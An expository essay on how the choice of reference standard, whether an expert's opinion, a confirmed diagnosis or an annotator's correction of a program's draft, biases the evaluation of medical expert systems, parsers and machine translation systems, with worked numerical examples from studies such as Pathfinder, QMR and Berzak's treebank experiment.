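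When the colleague's system gave a different answer from Cooley's, the colleague changed or added rules until the answers matched. Henrion instead rechecked the probabilities and costs with Cooley, who confirmed them. The model still recommended replacing trees that Cooley would have treated. Henrion explained that fungicide helps only if the tree has the infection and isn't already too damaged to recover, and that Cooley's own figures made this combination unlikely.

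Some invented figures show how this can happen. Say there is an 80% chance that a tree has phytophthora, but only one infected tree in four can still recover. Fungicide then saves the tree 20% of the time. If a saved tree is worth $60 more than a replacement, treatment gains $12 on average, which is less than the $15 price of a dose. The rule still recommends treatment because infection is likely, and it doesn't compare the expected gain with the price.

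Cooley found the explanation convincing and thought orchard owners should reconsider their usual treatment. The size of the disagreement is less certain, because Henrion's descriptions of it vary. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 1987) reports that Cooley had significantly overestimated the value of fungicide in some typical scenarios. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that treatment was barely worthwhile in a particular case. In the much later Lumina article, the model recommends replacement in many cases, and the article ends by telling readers to stop trying to fix sick apple trees with fungicide. The 1987 version is the safest to rely on.

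In *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, Henrion and Cooley (1987) describe the underlying disagreement as whether a builder should treat human reasoning under uncertainty as an ideal to imitate or as something unreliable to improve on. This choice determines which system is judged better. The rule-based system would have done better if judged against Cooley's original recommendations, because its builder had adjusted it to match them, while the influence diagram would have done better if judged against his revised opinion.

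There is a good case for preferring the revised opinion. Nathwani saw only columns of numbers, but Cooley heard the reasoning and could have rejected any step of it. He also kept the beliefs he was surest of and gave up a conclusion that didn't follow from them. On the other hand, the person explaining the model had built it and wanted to win an argument. Nobody compared treated trees with replaced ones, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Cooley's new opinion was true. Vaughan and colleagues similarly complained that in single-expert studies, including Heckerman's, it is hard to find a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the expert's own judgment.

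The model's answers could also depend heavily on a single figure from Cooley. In one part of the network, weather records made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but there were no reports of any. Cooley had put the chance of no reports at 2.5% if there was cold damage and 95% if there wasn't, which reduces the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 10% instead of 2.5%, it would have been 67%. Few experts can confidently distinguish 2.5% from 10%, and probability theory can't be used to determine which is right.

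### Mechanics and the order of tests

Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, studied the same question in motorcycle engine repair. Experienced mechanics said in what order they would test the parts that might explain a fault. They also estimated how long each test takes and how likely each part is to be the cause. If exactly one part is faulty and each test is conclusive, the quickest strategy on average is to test the parts in order of their ratio of time to probability, lowest first.

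For an engine that idled poorly, one mechanic would check the idle speed first (15 minutes, 26% likely), then a clogged jet (30 minutes, 11%), an air leak (15 minutes, 53%), and the accelerating pump (30 minutes, 11%). This order takes 50 minutes on average. Checking for the air leak first and the idle speed second reduces the average to 32 minutes. Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the calculated order saved an average of 14%.

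Kalagnanam and Henrion had proved that the calculated order minimizes the expected time, and they computed that time from the same estimates that produced the order. The calculated order therefore couldn't have come out slower, and only the size of the saving was in doubt. They checked that it kept its advantage when the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5, but they didn't time any repairs.

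One mechanic accepted the new order, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. He may have been wrong about the fastest order, or he may have wanted something other than speed. Kalagnanam and Henrion raised the possibility that mechanics had learned to maximize their income by taking as long as a customer would tolerate. A normative standard can show that a choice doesn't serve an expert's goal only if the evaluator has identified that goal correctly.

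### Is probability the right standard?

Defenders of probability argue that anyone who breaks its rules can be caught in a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Before renormalization, the odds-likelihood method gave diseases A, B and C probabilities of 0.94, 0.55 and 0.001. Someone who took these as fair prices would pay about $1.50 for three tickets, each worth $1 if the patient has that disease. The patient has exactly one of the diseases, so only one ticket pays out and the buyer loses about 50 cents whatever the diagnosis. Wise and Henrion also cite a proof by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that, under any reasonable way of scoring beliefs against what happens, no other single-number measure of uncertainty can beat probability. Cheeseman, in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that the theory was sufficient and researchers didn't need new ones.

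Critics can reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Even Wise and Henrion noted that fuzzy set theory deals with vagueness and Dempster-Shafer theory with the strength of evidence, while probability measures degrees of belief. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a person with no evidence about the streets can give zero support to both "icy" and "not icy" without offering to bet on either. Converting those zeros into probabilities and marking them wrong penalizes the theory on a question it does not address.

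The reply works better for describing evidence than for acting on it. A driver has to decide whether to set out, and a pathologist has to name a disease. Wise and Henrion pointed out that the rival approaches had no agreed rule for turning their numbers into decisions. Until these approaches have such a rule, their supporters can reject the probabilistic score but can't offer the driver a better answer.

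Even so, the Dutch book argument does not fully justify the standard these studies used. It shows only that a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another, and in the example of A and B, any probability from 0 to 0.4 for both being true would be consistent. Fuzzy set theory's 0.4 is within that range and counts as an error only because maximum entropy gives 0.24. The case for maximum entropy rests on further requirements, such as getting the same answer when the same information is described differently. Wise conceded that there is "no formally correct Bayesian way" to handle directly the uncertain information that expert systems receive. A supporter of probability could therefore accept every axiom and still dispute some of the scores.

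These scores also count errors that, as in the Pathfinder test, may not change the diagnosis. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity* (1992) cites earlier research showing that certainty factors and a widely used Bayesian scheme rank hypotheses in the same order under certain independence assumptions.

Some of MYCIN's faults don't depend on any theory of belief, so a supporter of certainty factors has as much reason to object to them as a Bayesian does. For example, Wise showed that MYCIN can give different answers to the same problem if the builder replaces a proposition with its opposite, such as "the valve is open" with "the valve is closed", and reverses the numbers to match.

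The imaginary machine also avoids most of the dispute, because it was either working or not. But Vaughan and colleagues had to decide how it behaved, and they made it rarely malfunction unless both readings were high. If one high reading had been enough to cause a malfunction, the test would have favored builders who gave their rules too much strength, and this might have closed much of the gap between the methods.

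## Confirmed diagnoses or an expert's opinion

Using confirmed diagnoses as the gold standard avoids the argument over probability theory, because whether a patient had Hodgkin's disease doesn't depend on the evaluator's theory of belief. It also allows a program to be judged right where the expert was wrong. Yet in their second test of Pathfinder, published in 1991, Heckerman and Nathwani again chose Nathwani's opinion over the confirmed diagnoses. Around the same time, Heckerman and other colleagues scored an internal medicine program against diagnoses from autopsies and published teaching cases, which raised other problems.

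### Two versions of Pathfinder

The second test compared two versions of the program, which by then covered over 60 diseases. The older version used simple Bayes. The newer one used a belief network, a diagram with arrows between features that affect each other's probabilities. For example, the color of the large cells depends partly on their type. The network contained 74,854 probabilities, compared with 16,620 for simple Bayes. The team could calculate most of the network's probabilities from others, so Nathwani supplied only 13,736.

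Heckerman and Nathwani took cases in sequence from the library of referrals to Nathwani. They rejected a case only if its slides were unavailable or the tissue wasn't from a lymph node. The 1988 test had allowed no two cases with the same diagnosis, so the new sample was probably closer to the usual mix of referrals. A community pathologist entered the features of 53 cases. Unlike the resident in 1988, this pathologist could look at the program's suggestions about what to check next and consult a library of over 4,000 images when unsure of a feature.

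Nathwani saw each list of features with both versions' probabilities, unlabeled and in random order. He again rated from 0 to 10 how well each set reflected his beliefs, and the belief network's average was 0.95 points higher. A permutation test, which reshuffles the ratings to see how often chance produces a result this extreme, gave a significance level of 0.007.

Heckerman and Nathwani looked for the reasons why the ratings differed by more than 1.5 points in 15 cases. The network was rated higher in 12 and lower in three. The pathologist had entered features that actually depended on each other in only three of the 12. A more common reason, found in five, was that the network had let Nathwani answer easier questions. Previously, he had to average over several kinds of cell in his head to estimate how often a disease produces large cells of a certain color. With the network, he could make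 a separate estimate for each kind. In two cases, he had learned more since the team built the older version.

The gap therefore can't be attributed to the inference method alone, unlike differences in the 1988 comparison, which gave every method the same numbers. The newer version also contained Nathwani's newer opinions, and Nathwani was the judge. A program built on someone's current opinions will probably agree with that person more than one built on their old opinions, even if the new ones are no more accurate.

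### Why they rejected the true disease

Scoring by the true disease lets luck affect the result in a single case, but Heckerman and Nathwani didn't consider this a serious objection because luck evens out over many cases. Suppose the findings indicate a 70% chance of Hodgkin's disease. If the patient turns out to have mononucleosis, a program that gives 70% has a larger squared error than one that gives 40% (0.49 against 0.16). Over ten patients with these findings, seven of whom have Hodgkin's disease, the first program has the smaller total error (2.1 against 3.0).

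The Pathfinder researchers were more concerned about who looks through the microscope. Experts usually make a diagnosis at a glance, and when asked to list the features they see, they report mostly those that confirm it. It is difficult to train them out of this, and practically impossible to check whether the training has worked. Such a list makes the diagnosis much easier to infer, so both versions of Pathfinder did well on experts' lists and the researchers could not tell them apart.

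Non-experts are less likely to know the answer in advance, but they overlook some features and misidentify others. The program then works from a faulty list, while the confirmed diagnosis rests on better observations and sometimes on expensive laboratory tests or the later course of the illness. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis as the standard, a non-expert's mistakes completely hid the difference between the two versions.

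Heckerman and Nathwani therefore gave Nathwani the same list as the program and asked for his probabilities, which made his answer a descriptive standard. This is a sensible way to test which version reasons better from a given list. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the newer version, the separate study is at least as relevant. It suggests that ordinary pathologists' mistakes at the microscope may matter more than the improvement in the program's reasoning. The estimated benefit of about $6,000 per case assumes that Nathwani's reading of the list was the best available guide to what the patient had.

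The confirmed diagnoses also depended partly on experts, because experts often establish diagnoses in pathology by examining the tissue. These cases came from a library of referrals to Nathwani, so his opinion had probably helped settle many of them.

### Why the program could not beat the expert

Simple Bayes led to the same diagnosis as the standard in 47 of the 53 cases, and the belief network did so in 50. The average loss was 340 micromorts for simple Bayes and 16 for the belief network, but the evidence for a difference (a significance level of 0.08) was weaker than the evidence from the ratings.

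Both averages depend on very few patients. All of the belief network's loss came from three cases, and the standard deviation of 104 implies that one of them contributed about 750 micromorts, nearly 90% of the total. For simple Bayes, the published figures imply that one patient accounted for about half to two-thirds of the loss. Leaving out that patient would cut the estimated benefit of the newer version by roughly half or more.

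As in 1988, no program could have a loss below zero, because both diagnoses are evaluated using the expert's probabilities. This can penalize a program for being right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that missing Hodgkin's disease loses 70 units of utility and treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's disease loses 5. The expert gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 20%, and the program gives it 2%. The expert should then choose Hodgkin's disease, because a 20% chance of losing 70 units is worse than an 80% chance of losing 5. The program should choose mononucleosis. Now suppose that of 100 patients with these findings, two actually have Hodgkin's disease.

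| How the evaluator calculates the loss | Expert's diagnosis | Program's diagnosis | Program's loss relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the expert's probabilities | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| From the 100 patients' confirmed diagnoses | 4.9 | 1.4 | −3.5 |

The program's diagnosis is better for these patients, but it appears 10 units worse when judged by the expert's probabilities. The ratings had a similar limit, because a perfect 10 meant a program's probabilities matched Nathwani's beliefs.

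This limit matters because Heckerman hoped to do more than imitate experts. In the preface to *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, he argues that traditional expert systems tend to repeat experts' mistakes, and that a system built on decision theory can give better recommendations. A test that used Nathwani's unaided answers as the standard could not have detected that improvement.

Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledged that the study could not show Pathfinder beating the expert. They argued that, given this limit, a loss of only 16 micromorts was strong evidence that the program was at least as accurate as he was. They also tested whether its losses differed from the expert's, which were zero in every case, and found a 12.5% probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large.

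That probability, 1 in 8, is weak support for their conclusion. The program had a loss in three cases and the expert in none, and the figure is probably the chance that all three losses would fall on the program's side at random, like three coin tosses all coming up heads. A test of this kind takes little account of how serious the losses are, so the result would have been about the same if each of the three diagnoses had killed the patient.

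The agreement in 50 cases is better evidence. When the program and Nathwani chose the same diagnosis, they were either both right or both wrong, so their scores against confirmed diagnoses could have differed by at most three cases out of 53. This holds even if Nathwani was often wrong. But the comparison is with Nathwani reading another pathologist's list, and he would probably have done better looking at the slide himself.

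As in 1988, Nathwani supplied the medical knowledge, the utilities, the ratings and the standard, and this time he also co-wrote the study with Heckerman. The pathologist who entered the features had recently trained with Nathwani as a fellow and knew most of Pathfinder's terminology. Heckerman and Nathwani chose this person partly for that reason, but a typical user's descriptions of the tissue would probably have been less like Nathwani's.

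### Teaching cases for internal medicine

QMR (Quick Medical Reference) succeeded INTERNIST-1, the internal medicine program whose scoring the Pathfinder team had once planned to copy. A group that included Heckerman converted the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base, which had about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, into a probabilistic model. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared the new model with QMR on 23 cases from a continuing education service for doctors. They scored each program by how high it ranked the reference diagnosis.

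| Method | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMR | 11 | 21 | 22 |
| Probabilistic version | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Simple Bayes | 13 | 20 | 23 |

Neither QMR nor simple Bayes differed significantly from the probabilistic version. Middleton and colleagues noted that simple Bayes may have done well because they had left out patients with more than one disease. The probabilistic version allowed for several diseases at once, while simple Bayes assumed exactly one, which was correct in every test case. An evaluator's choice of cases can thus favor a method even if the standard has nothing to do with the method's principles.

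The reference diagnoses came from outside the project, but they were not confirmed the way a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. A specialist wrote each case to illustrate a diagnosis, and the service's editors reviewed it, so the "correct" answer was the one the specialist had in mind. The specialist also scored each piece of information for its usefulness, and the researchers kept only findings that had positive scores and would be available early on. Someone who knew the answer therefore helped decide which findings the programs received, much as Nathwani's fellow experts tended to list features that fitted their diagnoses.

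The researchers also had to exclude many of their 62 cases. They dropped 21 because the main diagnosis was missing from one of the two knowledge bases, and three more because the patient had several diseases. They used another 15 during development. Leaving out diseases that a program doesn't cover makes sense in a comparison of methods, but it overstates how well the programs would work as diagnostic aids. QMR ranked the right disease first in 48% of the test cases. If it had succeeded at the same rate on every case whose diagnosis it contained, and failed on the 15 whose diagnosis it lacked, the figure would have been about 36%.

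In one test case the answer was celiac sprue, an intestinal disease in which the body absorbs food poorly. QMR didn't list it but put "malabsorption" first, which accurately described the patient's condition. Scoring by the rank of the reference diagnosis made this a complete failure. An expert judge might have given it partial credit, since a doctor who suspects malabsorption knows what to investigate next. Middleton and colleagues suggested that a later study could ask an expert which program's list best reflected the patient's probable condition given the findings.

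An outside answer can also expose errors in the data a program uses. When the team first ran a case of primary aldosteronism, a hormonal disorder, the probabilistic version gave the correct diagnosis a probability of zero. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with the disease and 3,000 women with it, so the software calculated that men had no chance of having it. The team changed the number of men to 1,000 and ran the case again. A standard calculated from the original statistics would also have given the correct diagnosis a probability of zero.

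### Conference cases and autopsies

At a clinicopathological conference, a doctor works through the record of a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013), which dates from 1993, used 20 such cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*. The gold standard was what pathologists had found at autopsy. The patients had between one and five disorders each, and 11 had more than one. The cases averaged 34 positive findings, compared with 18 in the teaching cases.

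Heckerman and Shwe compared three ways of using the probabilities in the converted knowledge base. Simple Bayes again assumed one disease per patient. Multimembership Bayes updated the odds of each disease separately, much as the odds-likelihood method had in Pathfinder. The third model, called noisy OR, allowed several diseases to cause the same finding independently. A finding is then absent only if every disease present has failed to cause it and nothing else has caused it either:

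P(finding absent) = (1 − q0) × (1 − q1) × … × (1 − qn)

Here q1 to qn are the probabilities that each disease present causes the finding, and q0 is the probability that it appears for some other reason. If one disease causes a fever 80% of the time, another 50% of the time, and q0 is 1%, the probability that a patient with both has no fever is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10%. Once a patient with a fever is found to have one of the diseases, the other becomes less likely.

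The noisy OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall. In one patient with four disorders, it gave five diseases a probability above 50%. Multimembership Bayes gave more than 50% to 43 of the 50 diseases that noisy OR ranked highest, because it doesn't lower the probability of one disease when another already explains a finding. Simple Bayes gave no disease more than 50%. Its probabilities have to add up to 1, so the patient's four disorders could average at most 25% each.

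Nathwani's sheets could not have revealed this kind of error, because he had to divide 100% among the diseases. His answers were therefore based on the assumption of a single disease, as were all the methods under test. The assumption does little harm for lymph nodes, but it is often wrong in internal medicine, where an autopsy can reveal four disorders whatever the evaluator assumed.

The evidence for noisy OR is limited. Heckerman and Shwe published bar charts of the probabilities for each patient, with no overall score or significance test. In some patients with a single disorder, simple Bayes came closer to the autopsy result. Even noisy OR ranked the right diagnosis 116th, 212th and 74th in three of the nine patients with only one disorder. On the 23 teaching cases, the same probabilistic model had ranked only one reference diagnosis lower than 70th.

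Those three failures may be due to errors in the model, or the findings in the record may have pointed to another diagnosis. Heckerman and Shwe noted that an autopsy shows the outcome, which need not be the best conclusion from the evidence the models received. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by giving the same findings to doctors who don't know the diagnosis. If most of them also missed the disease, a rank of 212th would be weaker evidence against the model.

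### Miller and Berner on external standards

Miller's editorial *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* treats experts' opinions as a last resort. It recommends published conference cases because each one ends in a definitive procedure, such as a laboratory test, biopsy or autopsy. It also describes a more demanding design for patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Researchers record the program's and the doctors' initial diagnoses, then follow the patients for a long time to obtain diagnoses that meet criteria set in advance. They exclude patients who still have no such diagnosis at the end.

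The follow-up design would have tested Pathfinder and QMR on the kind of patient their users see. Published cases can't do that, as Miller acknowledges, because someone has already solved them. Dropping the unsolved patients is also a problem, because a program that rated the evidence inconclusive may have been right about them. In Miller's lupus example, the four findings would not establish the disease even if an autopsy later confirmed it, so a program that gave lupus a high probability would match the record without enough evidence for its answer.

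Another objection to published cases is that journals choose hard or instructive ones, so diseases don't appear in their usual proportions. Suppose disease A is 50 times as common as disease B, but a certain set of findings is ten times as likely with B. In a clinic, five of every six patients with those findings have A. If a journal publishes the two diseases equally often, ten of every eleven published cases with those findings are B. A program that correctly favors A in the clinic would fail on most of those published cases. Middleton and colleagues found that giving every disease the same prior probability made no significant difference on their teaching cases, and suggested an unrepresentative mix of diseases as one possible reason.

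Knowing the answer also makes a published case look easier than it was. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, asked half the audience at clinicopathological conferences to estimate the probabilities of five possible diagnoses before the speaker announced the right one. The other half heard the answer and then estimated what they would have said without it. Of those who didn't know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 50% of those who did. Less experienced doctors showed this bias consistently, while more experienced doctors showed it only on easier cases. An evaluator who has read the autopsy report may likewise overestimate how clearly the findings pointed to the disease.

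Even when the correct diagnosis is known, evaluators disagree about how to score a program's list of diagnoses. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, calculated seven scores for QMR and three other programs on 105 cases. Whether a program listed the correct diagnosis was not consistently related to its other scores. Using confirmed diagnoses as the standard therefore doesn't settle which program is best, because the evaluator still has to decide how much credit to give for the rest of the list.

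Berner (2003), in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, discusses Miller's 1996 argument that the important comparison is between doctors with the program and doctors without it. Several studies had tried this since, but researchers still disagreed about how to measure the result. Berner considers diagnostic programs particularly hard to evaluate because they should influence both the diagnosis and what the doctor does next. For example, in a case of celiac sprue, QMR's answer of "malabsorption" didn't name the disease but could have led the doctor to the right tests. A program that listed celiac sprue in 20th place would get credit for it, even though the doctor might never read that far down the list.

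Using two standards for the same patient can separate poor reasoning from insufficient evidence. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, three senior specialists wrote an initial and a final diagnosis for each case. They worked independently, without seeing the models' answers, and a wider panel settled their disagreements. The specialists agreed closely on the main diagnosis, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that matches the initial diagnosis but not the final one may have reasoned as well as the early evidence allowed.

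Both standards are still expert opinions, and the initial one may be subject to hindsight bias. The researchers told the specialists to base the initial diagnosis only on the early clinical data, but the same specialists also used the complete record to write the final diagnosis. If they already knew how the illness developed, the bias that Dawson and colleagues measured could have made the later diagnosis seem obvious from the start. Asking different specialists for the initial diagnoses, and giving them only the early part of the record, would avoid this.

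## Reference parse trees made by correcting a parser

Nathwani wrote down his own diagnosis for each Pathfinder case before he saw the programs' answers, and his diagnoses changed little afterwards. Annotators, the people who label reference data for language software, often start from a program's draft instead and correct it, which is usually faster than starting from nothing. The corrected draft becomes the gold standard, and evaluators may then use it to score the program that produced the original.

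Parsing means marking the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each word, the annotator names the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the relation between them. In "You need help", "need" is the main verb, "you" depends on it as its subject, and "help" depends on it as its object. The result is a parse tree, and a collection of parse trees is a treebank. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) give an example in which the parser's draft marked "help" in this phrase as a verb. The annotator changed it to a noun and relabeled it as the object. The usual measure of accuracy is the labeled attachment score, the percentage of words with both the right head and the right label. The draft would get two words out of three on this phrase, because "help" had the right head but the wrong label.

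The practice goes back to the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text released in 1992. Its builders found that correcting a program's part-of-speech tags (labels such as "noun" and "verb") was faster than tagging from scratch and produced more consistent and accurate tags. Treebanks for German, French, Arabic and other languages followed the same method.

This method is still in use. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes how an expert corrected a parser's draft parses of property inventories from medieval Marseille in nine rounds, with each round's corrections used to train the next parser. The expert got through 1,804 sentences in 33 hours. The share of words the expert corrected fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Pizzorno suggests using this share to decide when to stop, since it requires no separate gold standard, but it would also fall if the expert became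 more willing to accept the drafts.

### Five annotators and two parsers

Berzak and colleagues tested whether annotators are biased towards the drafts they correct. They recruited five MIT students, three majoring in linguistics and two in engineering with a linguistics minor. Before the experiment, the students had trained for two months and then spent five months building a treebank of English written by learners.

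The test used 360 sentences from learners' essays. For each sentence, one student wrote a parse tree from scratch and another corrected it. Two more each corrected a parser's draft, one from Turbo and the other from RBG. A fifth student later judged the results. The roles changed at random from sentence to sentence, and nobody correcting a draft knew whether a person or a program had written it. To approve a line of a draft, the student had to delete a mark on it, so that nobody would approve a line by overlooking it.

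This produced three gold standards for the same sentences. The table gives each parser's labeled attachment score on all three.

| Gold standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's draft | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's draft | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's draft | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, were practically tied on the trees that people had made. Turbo scored almost seven points higher on trees corrected from its own draft, where it led RBG by more than four. RBG scored almost six points higher on trees corrected from its draft, where it led Turbo by more than three. An evaluator with only one of the parser-based standards would have picked whichever parser had produced the draft.

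Each parser also scored two to three points higher on trees made by correcting the other parser's draft than on trees people made without a draft. The two parsers gave the same head and label for 87% of the words, so a draft from one matched much of the other's output, including some of its mistakes.

### How a draft's mistakes become shared errors

Any parser mistake that the annotator misses becomes an error shared by the parser and the gold standard. Suppose a parser gets 900 of 1,000 words right, so its true accuracy is 90%. One annotator works from scratch and makes 50 mistakes, all on words the parser got right. Another corrects the parser's draft and fixes 50 of its 100 mistakes. Both standards are 95% accurate. But the parser scores 85% against the first, because they differ on 150 words, and 95% against the second, because they differ on only 50.

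The unaided standard can also be wrong, making the parser's score too low, because a person's independent mistakes count against the parser. Some of the gain that Berzak and colleagues measured may have corrected an unfairly low score. The judges' verdicts also suggest this. Where the standards differed, the judges preferred the answer from the human-made trees in 57–64% of cases and the parser-based answer in more than a third.

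Two people also worked on each human-made tree, while only one worked on each parser-based tree, and this extra checking might explain part of the judges' preference. It can't explain why each parser did best against the standard corrected from its own draft, since both parser-based standards got the same amount of human attention.

The judges most often preferred the human-made alternative when an annotator had approved an answer that only one parser had given. They did so in 74–85% of those cases, compared with 52–58% when both parsers had given the approved answer.

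### What later studies found

A Czech experiment seems at first to contradict these results. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators parsed some texts from scratch and corrected a parser's drafts of others. Without other aids, they scored 95.0% with drafts and 94.5% from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Parsing from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, and the annotators agreed with each other more when they had drafts.

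But Mikulová and colleagues measured the annotators' accuracy and didn't test how the choice of standard affected a parser's score. In the example above, two equally accurate standards gave scores ten points apart. Higher agreement between annotators isn't decisive either, because two people who correct the same draft can agree by missing the same mistake. Mikulová and colleagues also checked the annotators against answers made by comparing four versions of each text. Two of those versions had started as the parser's drafts, which may have favored the drafts slightly.

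Language models now write the draft parses that people correct. Kellert, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Switch*, used GPT-4.1 to parse conversations that mix Spanish and English. It scored 76% against trees that experts built by hand and 95% against human-corrected versions of its own output. Anchoring probably explains only part of the gap, because the reviewers could accept any plausible analysis and the scoring treated some similar labels as equal. Kellert and colleagues present the 95% as an improvement on earlier parsers, which scored up to 73% on other language pairs, but the 76% is the safer figure for that comparison.

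A larger experiment isolated the effect of suggestions, although on a different task and without experts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, some workers saw GPT-4's suggested labels for 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, and others saw no suggestions. Five workers labeled each excerpt, and a label entered the standard if at least three of them chose it.

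GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the conversations. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people based their decisions about vaccination on data, while workers with suggestions found 19. The suggestions didn't save time, though the assisted workers had an extra question to answer.

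This task leaves more room for interpretation than parsing does, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might be harder to sway. Berzak's trained students were also swayed, though less.

### Translations edited into references

Machine translation has the same problem in a stronger form, because most sentences have many good translations. One common measure, BLEU, scores a system from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences its output shares with a reference translation. If a translator makes the reference by editing a system's output, the reference keeps much of that system's wording, and the system scores well even if the translator has caught every mistake. The same could happen when doctors edit a language model's draft into a reference answer.

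Popović, Arčan and Lommel measured this in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation* (2016), using 653 sentences of news text in German, English and Spanish. Two statistical systems (S1 and S2) and two systems based on hand-written rules (R1 and R2) translated the sentences. Professional translators edited all four systems' outputs into references and ranked the unedited outputs. They ranked R1 best, followed by R2, S1 and S2.

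| Reference | S1 | S2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited from S1 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Edited from S2 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Edited from R1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Edited from R2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Independent translation | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| All four edited versions | 44.9 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

Every system ranked first when scored against the reference edited from its own output, including S2, which the translators liked least. Scoring against the reference edited from R1 gave the same ranking as the translators but greatly exaggerated R1's lead. An evaluator would also have to know which system was best before choosing it as the source of the reference.

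The independent translation wasn't biased toward anyone's draft, yet BLEU scores against it ranked S1 first and R2 last. One sentence shows why a single reference is so unreliable. S1 wrote "There are also a few cars off the road", and its editor left this unchanged. R2's edited version was "A few cars are also lying in the ditch", and the independent translator wrote "Also several cars ended up in a ditch." A system scored against any one of these could lose marks for using the wording of another. The independent translation worked much better with a measure that compares sequences of letters instead of words. Using all four edited versions together restored the translators' order even with BLEU.

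References edited from old drafts can also put newer systems at a disadvantage. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied Hindi references that human editors had made from the output of Amazon's older translation software. The references were closer to the old software's wording in 55% of segments and to a newer language model's in 24%.

Dhaipule and colleagues then trained the language model further in several ways. Training it to imitate the edited translations raised its BLEU score by 8.4 points, but the share of translations that passed every quality check in a set rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Their own training method lowered BLEU by one point and raised the pass rate by 14.9 points. The checks came from another language model, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Style and fluency improved, while accuracy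 fell somewhat. Even so, a team that relied on BLEU would have chosen a method that did worse on the quality checks.

In some recent references, language models supply both the draft and the corrections. The 2026 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, had ten language pairs without human references. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built substitutes for these and six other pairs (*In the Blind*, 2026). Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and a program chose one version of each, using other programs' estimates of quality, which need no reference. GPT-5.5 then edited the weakest choices, but its edited versions replaced only 29 documents.

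An early version of this procedure chose about 150 documents in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian where the task was Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues fixed this with a language check. They warn that any bias in the selection carries over into every evaluation that uses the references. Unedited GPT-5.5 translations make up 764 of the references, so they would get perfect marks on almost a quarter of the documents. Human raters later scored the references as high as the best competing systems in some language pairs and up to 17 points below them in others.

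### Remedies and what they cost

Drafts can help by preventing careless human errors. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled over 10,000 pieces of text in several languages for what they reveal about the speaker. The paper compares their labels with an expert's later corrections. The labels they applied were nearly always right, but for most categories they missed around half of those that belonged. For instance, they missed the label "vegetarian" for the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a language model had caught. The comparison covers only texts where there had been disagreement, so it exaggerates how careless the annotators were overall.

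Annotating from scratch removes the draft's influence but leaves such oversights in place, and it takes longer. Mikulová and colleagues estimated that drafts and other aids would save about 2,000 hours, or at least $21,000, on a single pass through two million words. That is a strong reason to use drafts for a whole treebank. For a test set of 50,000 words, the same rates imply a saving of only 50 hours and about $500, so evaluators can usually afford to annotate the test set from scratch and use drafts for the training data.

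Hiding the source of the draft is easy but doesn't achieve much, because people seem to be influenced by a plausible answer regardless of who wrote it. Berzak's students didn't know which drafts came from a parser, and the drafts still influenced them. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, majority votes by workers who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggested labels matched 40% of them. The figure was 81% to 87% among workers who saw the suggestions, whether or not the screen said that they came from an AI.

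Using drafts from several systems shares the advantage among them. To compare two speech translation systems, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) had professionals edit the output of both into additional references, as described in *Extending the MuST-C Corpus for a Comparative Evaluation of Speech Translation Technology*. For *MMTE* (2024), a test of how well software translates metaphors, annotators chose among and edited drafts from four systems, and a panel of translators then picked the best results. Using several drafts takes more editing or reading time per sentence, and a system that supplied no draft is still at a disadvantage.

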